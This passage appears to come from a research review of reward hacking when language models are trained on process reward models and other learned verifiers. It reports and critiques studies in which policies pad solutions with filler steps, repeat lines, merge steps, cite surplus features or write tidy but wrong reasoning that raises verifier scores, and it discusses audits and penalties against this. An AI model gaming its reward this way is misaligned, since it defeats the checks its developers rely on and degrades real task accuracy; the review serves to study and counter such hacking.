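Zhang and colleagues also used their verifiers to guide beam search with fixed policies. The conditional verifier scored each partial solution by S_t, which never rises as the solution grows longer. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with 4 and 100 samples, averaged over three runs, for the best beam width they tried. The Qwen verifiers guided a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and the Llama verifiers guided Llama 3.1 8B. The IPRM verifier derives step scores from final answers alone.

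| Verifier | Qwen, 4 | Qwen, 100 | Llama, 4 | Llama, 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORM | 51.9% | 60.7% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PRM | 52.1% | 60.1% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| PQM | 52.7% | 61.1% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| IPRM | 49.5% | 52.6% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| Conditional | 56.1% | 64.1% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

With the Qwen policy, the conditional verifier leads by about three points at both budgets. With Llama the lead is smaller, and at 100 samples PQM is slightly ahead. Training with the ordinary PRM made a policy repeat itself almost without limit, but search with it still became more accurate as the number of samples grew. A verifier can therefore be useful for scoring a fixed policy's outputs even if it is a poor training target. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the repeat score in search, so it is unknown whether the conditional verifier selected less filler.

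### A length collapse that the arithmetic doesn't predict

To test whether the logarithm was necessary, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on several variants of the step reward. One used the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, and another used the logarithm of PQM's. A third, the linear variant, kept the conditional verifier but used 1 − h as the reward instead of log(1 − h). In all three runs, response length collapsed and self-checking phrases such as "let's verify" disappeared. All three policies scored 71.4% on MATH500.

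Training on the logarithm of the PRM's score collapses because the policy can raise its reward by writing less. Adding logarithms ranks solutions the same way as multiplying the scores, so every step that scores below 1 lowers the total. The conditional reward has the same form, but h covers only the new risk in each step, so each doubt lowers the total only once.

With the linear variant, the policy unexpectedly shortened its solutions. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so an extra step never lowers the total, and a harmless filler step with h = 0.01 adds 0.99. The policy should therefore have padded its solutions, by the same arithmetic that explains Gao's 140 steps.

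The baseline probably doesn't explain this result, despite its effect in Cheng's experiments. Zhang and colleagues averaged future reward over all 8,192 token positions that a response could fill. For a response of ten 80-token steps that each earn 1, this baseline is about 0.54. Even the last step has a higher future reward than that, and the early steps have a much higher one, so a longer response should still have the advantage. The ordinary PRM run also used this kind of baseline, and its responses grew longer.

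Perhaps the policy split its text into very short steps, or perhaps the verifier gave unfamiliar filler an h close to 1, so that the filler earned almost no reward. Neither explains why responses became so much shorter than they were at the start. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation and don't print step counts or example responses for this run. The linear variant and the PRM's logarithm have identical accuracy figures on four of the six test sets, so both sets of results may come from checkpoints close to the untrained policy. The experiment does show that the linear reward trained badly and that the sign of a step reward isn't enough to predict whether responses will grow or shrink.

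### Tidy steps with a wrong answer

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the product of a PRM's step scores, without checking the answer. The PRM's reward rose quickly while the share of right answers barely moved. However, they measured this on problems selected for being too hard for the policy, where other training methods also made little progress, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The final accuracies are clearer evidence. The model scored 31.2% on GSM8K and 14.2% on MATH500 after training on the product, compared with 71.1% and 39.8% after training with verifiable rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, though, the two methods were less than one percentage point apart on both benchmarks.

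The printed example of hacking doesn't repeat itself. It answers a question about circles and squares drawn inside one another, under headings such as "Identify the given shapes and their relationships", and gets the wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues also scored this kind of output with a second PRM. Responses from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 with the PRM used in training but 0.03 with the second, so the policy had evidently learned to raise its score with one particular PRM.

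They also found that wrong responses with high scores tended to have more words and more steps than wrong responses with low scores, although multiplying step scores favours short solutions. The PRM may have scored each step so close to 1 that extra steps barely lowered the product. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for endless loops.

The proposed remedy, VeriGate, uses the PRM only when every sampled response to a problem is wrong, because verifiable rewards can't rank the responses in that case. Before training, all sampled responses were wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems. Within each all-wrong group, the algorithm credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 72.1% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH500. Without the restriction to all-wrong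 groups, it reached 67.7% and 34.0%.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the final credits don't change if the policy finds a style that shifts or rescales the initial credits of every response to a problem equally. Filler changes them unequally, because it lengthens some responses more than others. If one wrong response has five steps scored 0.9 and another has fifteen, the scores summed from the first step are 4.5 and 13.5, so the longer response gets more credit. VeriGate still uses the summed credit that Cheng and colleagues blame for collapse, but seems to avoid the worst of the collapse by using the PRM less often. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how repetitive VeriGate's output was.

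### Whether the scoring rule decides the form of the hack

If the scoring rule determined how a policy hacks the reward, we could predict what the policy learns to write from arithmetic alone. The table compares that prediction with the outcome of each run.

| Step reward | Arithmetic favours | Policy learned to write | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of positive scores | More steps | Over 140 near-empty steps | Gao and colleagues |
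| Sum of positive scores | More steps | Long, repetitive text | Zhang and colleagues |
| Sum, with wrong steps negative | Safe steps | Plans without solutions | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mean, plus an overall verdict | Extra easy steps | Needless sub-steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Minimum | Few, safe steps | Empty or irrelevant replies | Cheng and colleagues |
| Logarithm of PRM scores | Fewer steps | Short responses | Zhang and colleagues |
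| Sum of 1 − h | More steps | Short responses | Zhang and colleagues |
| Product | Few, confident steps | Tidy wrong reasoning | Agrawal and colleagues |

The prediction is right about length in most rows. Comparisons within a single study are the most useful because the verifier stays the same. Cheng's policy wrote plans when rewarded with the sum of the step scores and birthday wishes when rewarded with the minimum. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar reversal. Under another step-based reward, which had no penalty tied to steps, their policy collapsed to a single step instead of adding more. When they rewarded whole solutions without constraining the format, the policy appended unrelated problems that it had already solved.

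But the rule isn't the only influence on length. Changing the baseline made Cheng's policy write one very long step under the same minimum rule, and the linear variant's result completely contradicts what the arithmetic predicts.

The rule also doesn't determine what the extra text will be. Gao and Cheng both trained policies on summed scores. Gao's policy wrote nonsense, which its PRM gave small positive scores. Cheng's PRM gave negative scores to wrong steps but high scores to planning, and the policy wrote plans. Summing rewards whatever the verifier overrates, so the policy repeats a line verbatim only when the verifier keeps rewarding that line.

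## Tests of the verifier itself

Training runs show how a policy exploits a verifier's mistakes. Researchers can also look for those mistakes directly by changing a solution in one known way and comparing the scores before and after. If a verifier penalised repetition, its score would fall when someone pasted in a repeated line.

### Eight edits to a solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight 7-billion-parameter PRMs this way, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used the score of each solution's last step. The Qwen PRM detects the first error, so they used the lowest step score. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts have marked the first error in each solution, and GPT-4o made the edits. Four of the eight edits keep the meaning and should not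 change the score, while the others should lower it. The table shows the average change in score.

| Edit | Ideal effect | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase a step | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make a step wordier | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make a step terser | None | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step internally | None | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Large drop | −0.32 | −0.20 |
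| Change the numbers in the question | Large drop | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Large drop | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | Large drop | −0.07 | −0.20 |

None of these edits repeats a step, inserts a bare heading or adds a closing remark. The wordier version comes closest, but it pads an existing step instead of adding a new one. Its tiny effect suggests that wordiness within a step barely changes these PRMs' scores. They could still give a high score to a separate step that adds nothing.

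*CoLD* (2025), in contrast, assumes that length does bias PRM scores, and subtracts an estimate of that bias. The two findings may differ because the PRMs differ. Either way, correcting for length would do little about "And we're done!", because it is among the shortest steps a policy can write.

The edits to the question are relevant to a different kind of repetition, in which the repeated lines belong to another problem, as in the f(x) loop in Zhang and colleagues' transcript. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07. A verifier that depends so little on the question is ill-equipped to penalise such lines.

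Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, because changing the numbers in the question lowers the solution's score by 0.85 even though the solution is just as fluent. They also write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises a swapped question while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to, but the averages in the table show the opposite.

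*PRMBench* (2025) tests for redundancy. Its redundancy category contains steps that a reader could delete without affecting the solution's correctness, and another category contains reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. Solutions in the redundancy category average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are faulty. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still reports the two categories separately.

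### Rising reward, flat accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. This second policy answered every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

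The minimum rule explains both that line and the birthday wishes in Cheng and colleagues' runs. The policy repeated the line across problems but not within an answer.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because 4% on AIME 2024 is about one problem and a model this small would probably have stayed near zero with any reward. Better reasoning can't explain the rise in reward, so that rise is more informative.

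To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because it would include any reward for repeated steps, which are still repeated after rephrasing. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how long or repetitive the solutions were.

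They also showed that they could construct text that raised the smaller Skywork PRM's scores when they attached it to flawed solutions.

### A task with an exact reward for reasoning

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can grade every line of reasoning exactly, so the error in a PRM's scores can be measured precisely. No program can grade ordinary mathematical solutions this way.

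In this task, a gate is a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Each case has ten features, including the user's role, the destination of a message and whether the message contains credentials. The gate applies the first rule that matches the case. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy receives the rules, a case and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program then lists the features that the explanation cites.

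A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if you remove any one of them. The program finds every such set and computes two quantities:

- Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason gives the highest share.

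The true reward is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for a wrong decision or for exceeding a length limit.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made faulty verifiers by breaking one part of this calculation at a time. The sufficiency verifier checks only how far the cited features determine the decision, so it cannot detect surplus ones. For example, a case might have one minimal sufficient reason, consisting of three features.

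| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three that matter | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Below 1 |
| The three and five others | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

The sufficiency verifier ranks the padded explanation above the one that cites two features, although the padded explanation has a lower true reward. Like filler steps, the surplus features are true of the case but contribute nothing to the explanation.

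### The audit and the training runs

Before training any policy, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier on explanations they constructed for 60 cases. Some explanations were complete, and some cited half of a minimal reason. Others cited every feature, no features or only irrelevant ones, or gave the wrong decision. They measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also measured its signed gap, which is the average amount by which its score exceeds the true reward. They call a verifier optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

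They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, for 150 updates with each verifier, while the exact program scored every explanation in parallel. The model's true reward started at 0.731. The table shows one run per verifier. Its audit figures come from a second audit on the training gates, done after these runs. In the audit before training, the sufficiency verifier's selection error was almost the same, at 0.208.

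| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward | Features cited | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| 15% random errors | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 | 71 → 51 |
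| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 | 5.0 → 3.3 | 62 → 41 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 |

On 96 cases from gates that the policy hadn't trained on, the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more features. One explanation from late in training, for a blocked email, cited eight features, including the sender's role, lack of authentication and earlier violations. Only three of the eight mattered, but the explanation scored 1.00 with the sufficiency verifier, against a true reward of 0.55.

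The explanations became shorter while this happened and ended at about the same length as those from the exact run, so a length penalty would not have detected the padding. The recall-only reward included a penalty for exceeding a length limit, and the policy still padded its explanations. Zhang and colleagues' repeat score would probably miss the padding too, because each surplus feature is described in different words.

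The recall-only verifier and the verifier with random errors had nearly the same selection error, and both runs ended well below the exact run. But the policy padded its explanations only in the recall-only run. The recall-only verifier never penalises surplus, so it always favours adding more, while random errors don't favour any particular habit.

With the exact reward, the policy cited fewer features and its explanations improved, so a better verifier removed the fault here. The improvement came from the precision term. For a PRM, the equivalent would be a separate score for redundancy.

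Combining precision and recall into an F1 score can still hide padding. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on five real gates from public access-control software. The model trained with the sufficiency verifier had the highest F1 of the six models compared, 0.779, because its recall of 0.965 made up for a precision of only 0.702. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but someone looking only at F1 would have had no reason to suspect this model of padding.

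### How far the result carries

Most of the faulty verifiers in this experiment are programs with a deliberate flaw, and only the language-model judge is learned. The experiment therefore shows how a known blind spot affects training, but not how often trained PRMs have one. No policy had more than 4 billion parameters. Responses were limited to 220 tokens, which left little room for loops, and the padding consisted of extra reasons rather than repeated lines.

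The size of the damage also failed to replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues measured damage as the true reward after exact training minus the true reward after training with the faulty verifier. For the sufficiency verifier, it averaged 0.218 in the original runs. They then rewrote the training program in different software and compared the two verifiers ten more times, on two small models. Damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and was more than two standard errors above zero in seven of the ten comparisons. The policy trained with the faulty verifier always cited more features than the exactly trained one.

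They tested several explanations for the smaller damage, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision of the model, but none accounted for it. Giving one model more preparatory training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, and they conclude that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so this result is only suggestive.

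A formula fitted to the original runs predicts the damage from a verifier as the product of its selection error, the share of updates that carried any training signal, and a constant that is larger for optimistic verifiers. In the first replication, it predicted damage of 0.311 from the sufficiency verifier, and the actual damage was 0.084. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, but the original constants didn't fit the new runs.

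### Verifiers that reason in text

A PRM that writes out its reasoning before judging a step might recognise a line it has already checked. Rahman and colleagues compared two verifiers with 14 billion parameters each, one that gave only a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, and one that explained each verdict first. When the reward was the verdict on the whole solution, the policy trained with the explaining verifier averaged 47.4% accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems, against 44.1% with the verdict-only verifier and 43.9% with verifiable rewards.

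The explanations didn't prevent step inflation once the reward included the share of correct steps. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270, reaching the correct answer of 70 both times. The longer solution has separate steps for noting that 17 is a number in base b, for writing it as 1·b + 7 and for simplifying this to b + 7. All three steps are correct, so marking them as correct is not a verifier error.

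In another set-up, the verifier partly caused the problem. Rahman and colleagues updated the policy only on steps where the verdict on the step agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. The number of steps grew again, and the verifier marked few steps as wrong in the resulting long solutions because the padding made them harder to judge.

The opposite hack, merging a whole solution into one step, appeared when each correct step in a K-step solution earned 1/K. The training algorithm favors a single step because it subtracts the average step reward from every step. If the average is 0.2, each of five correct steps ends up with 0, while a single correct step keeps 0.8. Rahman and colleagues explain the hack differently, saying that a single step earns the full reward of 1 while several steps dilute it, but the rewards of a fully correct solution add up to 1 however many steps it has. A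 per-step deduction also produced the giant steps in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and a more accurate verifier wouldn't have changed that deduction.

The explaining verifier also accepted repetition. In one response, the policy answered 2.5 to a problem whose answer is 204. It then added an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by a number, solved it, and repeated it. The verifier scored the response 1.0. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a format check that accepts exactly one answer and no text after it, and training on the overall verdict was then stable. The same check would rule out closing remarks like those in the daps transcript, but not a loop that begins before the answer.

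### Telling the judge to look for repetition

The critique-writing model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares two responses and chooses which is better. It earns a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if GPT-5-mini, the language model used as a judge, finds that its critique makes the same main points as a human's.

The bonus initially depended on recall, the share of the human's points that the critique also made. The model wrote far too many criticisms, much as the recall-only verifier led to surplus reasons in the gate experiment. Switching to F1 penalized surplus points, but the repeated critiques appeared in longer runs after the switch. Responses became very long and the bonus kept rising, while the reward for right choices fell.

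Repetition shouldn't raise F1 if the judge counts correctly. Suppose the human makes three points and the model makes one of them three times. If the judge counts the repeated point once, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5, which doesn't earn the bonus because the bonus requires more than 0.5. If the judge counted each copy as a separate match, F1 would be 1. Such a miscount would explain the hack, but the paper doesn't identify the judge's error.

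The developers then added a repetition check, under which the judge sets precision, recall and F1 to zero if a critique makes the same point several times. They don't compare runs with and without this check, so its effect is unknown. Their vocabulary count is mildly encouraging, since the final model's critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model trained only on right choices. But the count covers all critiques together, so it could be high even if individual critiques were repetitive.

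The developers attribute stable training to a different rule, which withholds the bonus whenever the choice is wrong. Without this rule, critique quality stagnated or declined late in training. The rule had little effect on accuracy. Scores on seven test sets average 63.4% with it and 62.8% without it, although the paper gives the first average as 64.8%.

The repetition check also applied only indirectly to most of the training data. Of the 164,062 examples, 36,255 had human critiques. For the rest, a second learned model trained on the judge's scores predicted the bonus, so it would have had to learn the repetition penalty from the scored examples.

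### What an audit can predict before training

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how it will behave in training. In a trial on 49 critiques with human labels, GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels on 42, whether it used recall or F1, so the trial did not reveal that recall would fill the critiques with surplus points. Rahman and colleagues' terse verifier was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but training with it produced the weaker policy.

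The gate audit was more useful because it included padded explanations. It showed before training that the sufficiency verifier would score padding too highly, and Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the rise in cited features before the run. The audit was also accurate for the language-model judge. That judge's selection error was only 0.090, and the policy ended about level with the exactly trained ones. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected hacking because the judge's average score at the start of training was 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. This was a single run, and the judge had the narrow task of listing the features that an explanation cited. A program then computed the reward, including the precision term.

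An optimistic verifier with a high selection error doesn't always lead to padding. The decision-only verifier was optimistic and ranked explanations little better than chance, but nearly every explanation contained the right decision and so got the same score. In 137 of 150 updates, there was no difference in scores to learn from. A short trial run is enough to reveal this.

An audit of a PRM for repetition would add a repeated line, a bare heading or a closing remark to right and wrong solutions, and compare the scores with those of the originals. Gao and colleagues' padded solution about baseball cards was a small test of this kind. The comparison has to use the rewards that the policy will receive, with the same scoring rule and baseline, because step inflation and merging can occur even when every verdict is correct. Such an audit could predict whether padding will raise the reward, but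 not how much accuracy the policy will lose or whether it will discover the padding.

Selection error has a more direct meaning in search, where it is the chance that best-of-2 returns the worse of the two texts. Search doesn't change the policy, so an audit for search can use solutions sampled from that policy, with filler in the same proportions as in the search.

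## How much repetition appears without a learned verifier

Language models got stuck in repetitive loops years before anyone used learned verifiers to guide their reasoning. If the models tend to loop even without a verifier, the verifier may fail to reject repetition rather than cause it, and a better verifier might leave much of it in place.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that choosing the most likely text makes output bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Their examples included beam search that ranked partial texts by the model's own probabilities, with no verifier. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the set of tokens that holds most of the probability. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the standard training objective,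 because models trained on it make repeats more likely than they are in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, made the text less repetitive.

### How a repeated phrase sustains itself

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so repeating a phrase can make the model more likely to produce it again. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as the number of copies of "Answer is A" in the context grew. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect is usually stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that the effect is strong when a model always takes its most likely token and weaker when the model samples at random.

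Self-reinforcement makes long runs of filler more likely even without a search. With a fixed 5% chance per line, ten filler lines in a row almost never occur. If the probability instead climbs with each copy, from 5% to 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and then 99% for the remaining lines, the chance of ten in a row is about four in a thousand. That is close to the figure for the earlier example of a search over 16 candidates, in which filler didn't reinforce itself. Search and self-reinforcement can also compound. When a verifier keeps one repeated line, the policy writes its next candidates with that line in the context, so more of them will probably be repeats.

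Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for what causes repetition in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. When the model predicts a token, most of its attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token) goes to the beginning of the text and the last 128 tokens. Once a loop fills those 128 tokens, they receive even more attention. The model had often begun repeating ideas in different words before it repeated any wording.

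Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why it starts. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that loops start where the next useful step is hard to learn. Suppose the training text continues with a useful step 70% of the time and a restatement 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each 14%. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most likely continuation, even though the training text usually moved forward.

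They reproduced this with small models trained to find paths through a graph. The models kept returning to the start. When they always took the most likely move, they reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. In mathematics, a natural equivalent of returning to the start would be restating the question, as in the hypothetical beam search on the baker's problem.

### Loop rates in reasoning models

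Pipis and colleagues also measured looping in nine open-weight reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. No verifier selected any of the text. They sampled 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens per problem and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. The table shows six of the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. It also includes the results of a looser test.

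| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

The looser test is much less reliable on mathematics. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this test had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing the expression (33/(2√14))y.

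The OpenThinker3 models were trained on text written by QwQ-32B. The smaller one looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, so it can't simply have copied its teacher's loops. Most of the models also looped more on hard problems, which fits the idea that loops start where the next step is hard to find.

Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They looped more on easy problems, because they often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." These lines closely resemble the closing remarks in the daps transcript, although no verifier had selected them here. Light reinforcement learning barely changed the looping rate, which was 43% before it and 45% after.

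These rates are too high to serve as a baseline for search or training, where the policy normally samples at random. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Word Salad Chopper* when they counted text blocks that nearly duplicated earlier ones. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, the share of such blocks fell from 52.1% at temperature 0 to 10.9% at 0.6. They write that a model is unlikely to escape once it starts repeating itself, but their figures support this mainly at temperature 0. At 0.6, only 13.8% of the blocks after repetition began on AIME 2025 were repeats, so the model must often have stopped repeating itself.

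Duan and colleagues tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits. Qwen3-8B looped on 29.3% of these but only 3.3% of AIME 2025 problems. Many of the LoopBench loops were strings of digits, which every kind of model produced. Repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models. The rate was 10.4% for Qwen3-8B and 1.7% for its base model.

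### Looping after training on rubric scores

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured looping before and after training on a learned verifier's scores. The policy was Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Each training problem had a rubric, a checklist of about seven or eight items such as a necessary intermediate result or a common mistake. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged which items a solution satisfied. One training method, Rubrics as Rewards, turned these judgements into a single reward for the whole response, while the step-wise method assigned them to individual steps.

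They then sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and counted a response as looping if it met any of four conditions:

- it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases;
- the heading "### Step 1" appeared more than once;
- any step headings were repeated;
- more than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates.

| Model | Looping | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise | Self-correction phrases per response |
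| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Whole-response rubric reward | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

Xie, Zhao and colleagues describe the 48.1% looping rate as reward hacking, saying the policy learned to correct and recheck itself because the rubric rewards visible effort. But the untrained model looped more often by the same test, at 56.8%, so training on the whole-response reward lowered the looping rate.

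The average number of self-correction phrases per response rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 after it. Given the initial average, at most about 4% of the untrained model's responses could have contained more than 20. More than half of its responses must therefore have met one of the other conditions, by restarting at "### Step 1", repeating headings or duplicating paragraphs. Repeated headings like those in Zhang and colleagues' transcript may thus be common before any training on a verifier's scores. After training, much of the looping was probably self-correction. In one printed response, the policy never wrote a step heading, used 63 self-correction phrases and reached the length limit without giving an answer.

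The untrained model's looping responses were also more accurate than its others. Perhaps it often finished a solution and then wrote it out again from step 1, which counts as looping under the test even if the second copy does no harm. Xie, Zhao and colleagues don't report how many responses met each condition, so this is a guess. Duan and colleagues found a looping rate of 3.3% for Qwen3-8B on the same competition, and the difference shows how much the rate depends on the test, the prompt and the reasoning mode.

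The rise in self-correction could still be reward hacking, but the incentive is weaker than Xie, Zhao and colleagues suggest. The judge marks each rubric item as satisfied or not, so checking the same result twice can't earn credit for the item twice. However, a response that tries several approaches has more chances to satisfy an item, and some items reward alternative solutions.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards alone might also have increased self-correction. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained such a model with the DAPO algorithm but didn't include it in the looping analysis. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter policy, both rubric rewards led to longer responses than DAPO did, which is some evidence that the rubric encouraged the extra text.

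### Why rewarding single steps might reduce looping

The step-wise method changes which tokens receive credit:

1. The judge decides whether the solution satisfies each rubric item and names the step that the item concerns.
2. Each satisfied item adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Items for expected steps share a total of 0.8, mistakes share −1.0, and items for especially good ideas share 1.0.
3. For each step number, the program adds up the amounts, subtracts the average across the eight responses to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation.
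4. The result goes only to the tokens in that step, on top of the usual credit for a right answer.

Suppose the baker's rubric has two items for expected steps, worth 0.4 each, and one of them is "multiplies 4 by 12 to get 48". If four of the eight responses satisfy this item in step 1 and the other four attempt it there but fail, the first four get 0.4 and the others get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.2, so step 1 gets a credit of +1 in the successful responses and −1 in the others. If all eight responses succeed, the credit is 0 in all of them.

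With the step-wise reward, a repeated step that matches no rubric item gets no rubric credit. Under the whole-response reward, the same step would share the credit earned by the rest of the solution, so training would reinforce a loop whenever the response around it scored well. This difference could explain why looping fell to 26.5% with the step-wise reward. The credit for a right answer still goes to every token, including those in loops, which may be why the rate didn't fall further.

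The two rubric rewards used the same rubrics, judge and training problems, so the difference between 48.1% and 26.5% is good evidence that how a verifier's scores are converted into rewards affects looping. The policy's original tendency to loop can't explain the difference. But Xie, Zhao and colleagues report looping for only one policy, and their claim that no response can raise its overall credit by gaming the rubric is too strong. A step that satisfies more rubric items than the steps it is compared with still gains credit, whether or not it improves the solution.

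Dividing credit by step also gave the policy a new way to hack the reward. Without the averaging across responses, the policy put its whole solution under "### Step 1", and average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%. One such step was more than 4,000 tokens long, and in it the policy repeatedly rechecked its work.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

Developers can also discourage repetition without a verifier by lowering the scores that a model gives to tokens it has already used. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once a token has appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts more with each use. The standard repetition penalty, like the presence penalty, does not depend on how often the token has appeared.

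Mathematical text has to repeat many tokens. A frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the logit of the equals sign by 6 after 20 uses, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 400. Xie, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6.

| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% |
| Repetition | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% |
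| Presence | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% |
| Frequency | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% |

The presence penalty did little harm here, but it may not reduce looping much either. Xie, Zhao and colleagues used a presence penalty of 1.5 throughout their evaluation, and the untrained model still looped in 56.8% of responses.

Penalising repeated sequences works better than penalising single tokens. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from file compression that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies. At each token, their program finds the longest match between the most recent text and the 512 tokens before it. It gives the lowest adjustment to a token that would extend the match and the highest to a token absent from that window. At the strength they used, this reduces the odds of continuing a loop, relative to an unused token, by a factor of up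 to about 15. On AIME and a set of science questions, it removed practically all loops from two reasoning models, even at temperature 0, without lowering their scores.

A factor of 15 wouldn't break an established loop in which each next token has a probability above 0.999, so the penalty probably works by stopping loops early. It also can't detect an argument repeated in new words. Ginart and colleagues warn that it may interfere with intended repetition, such as a request to write a letter 100 times.

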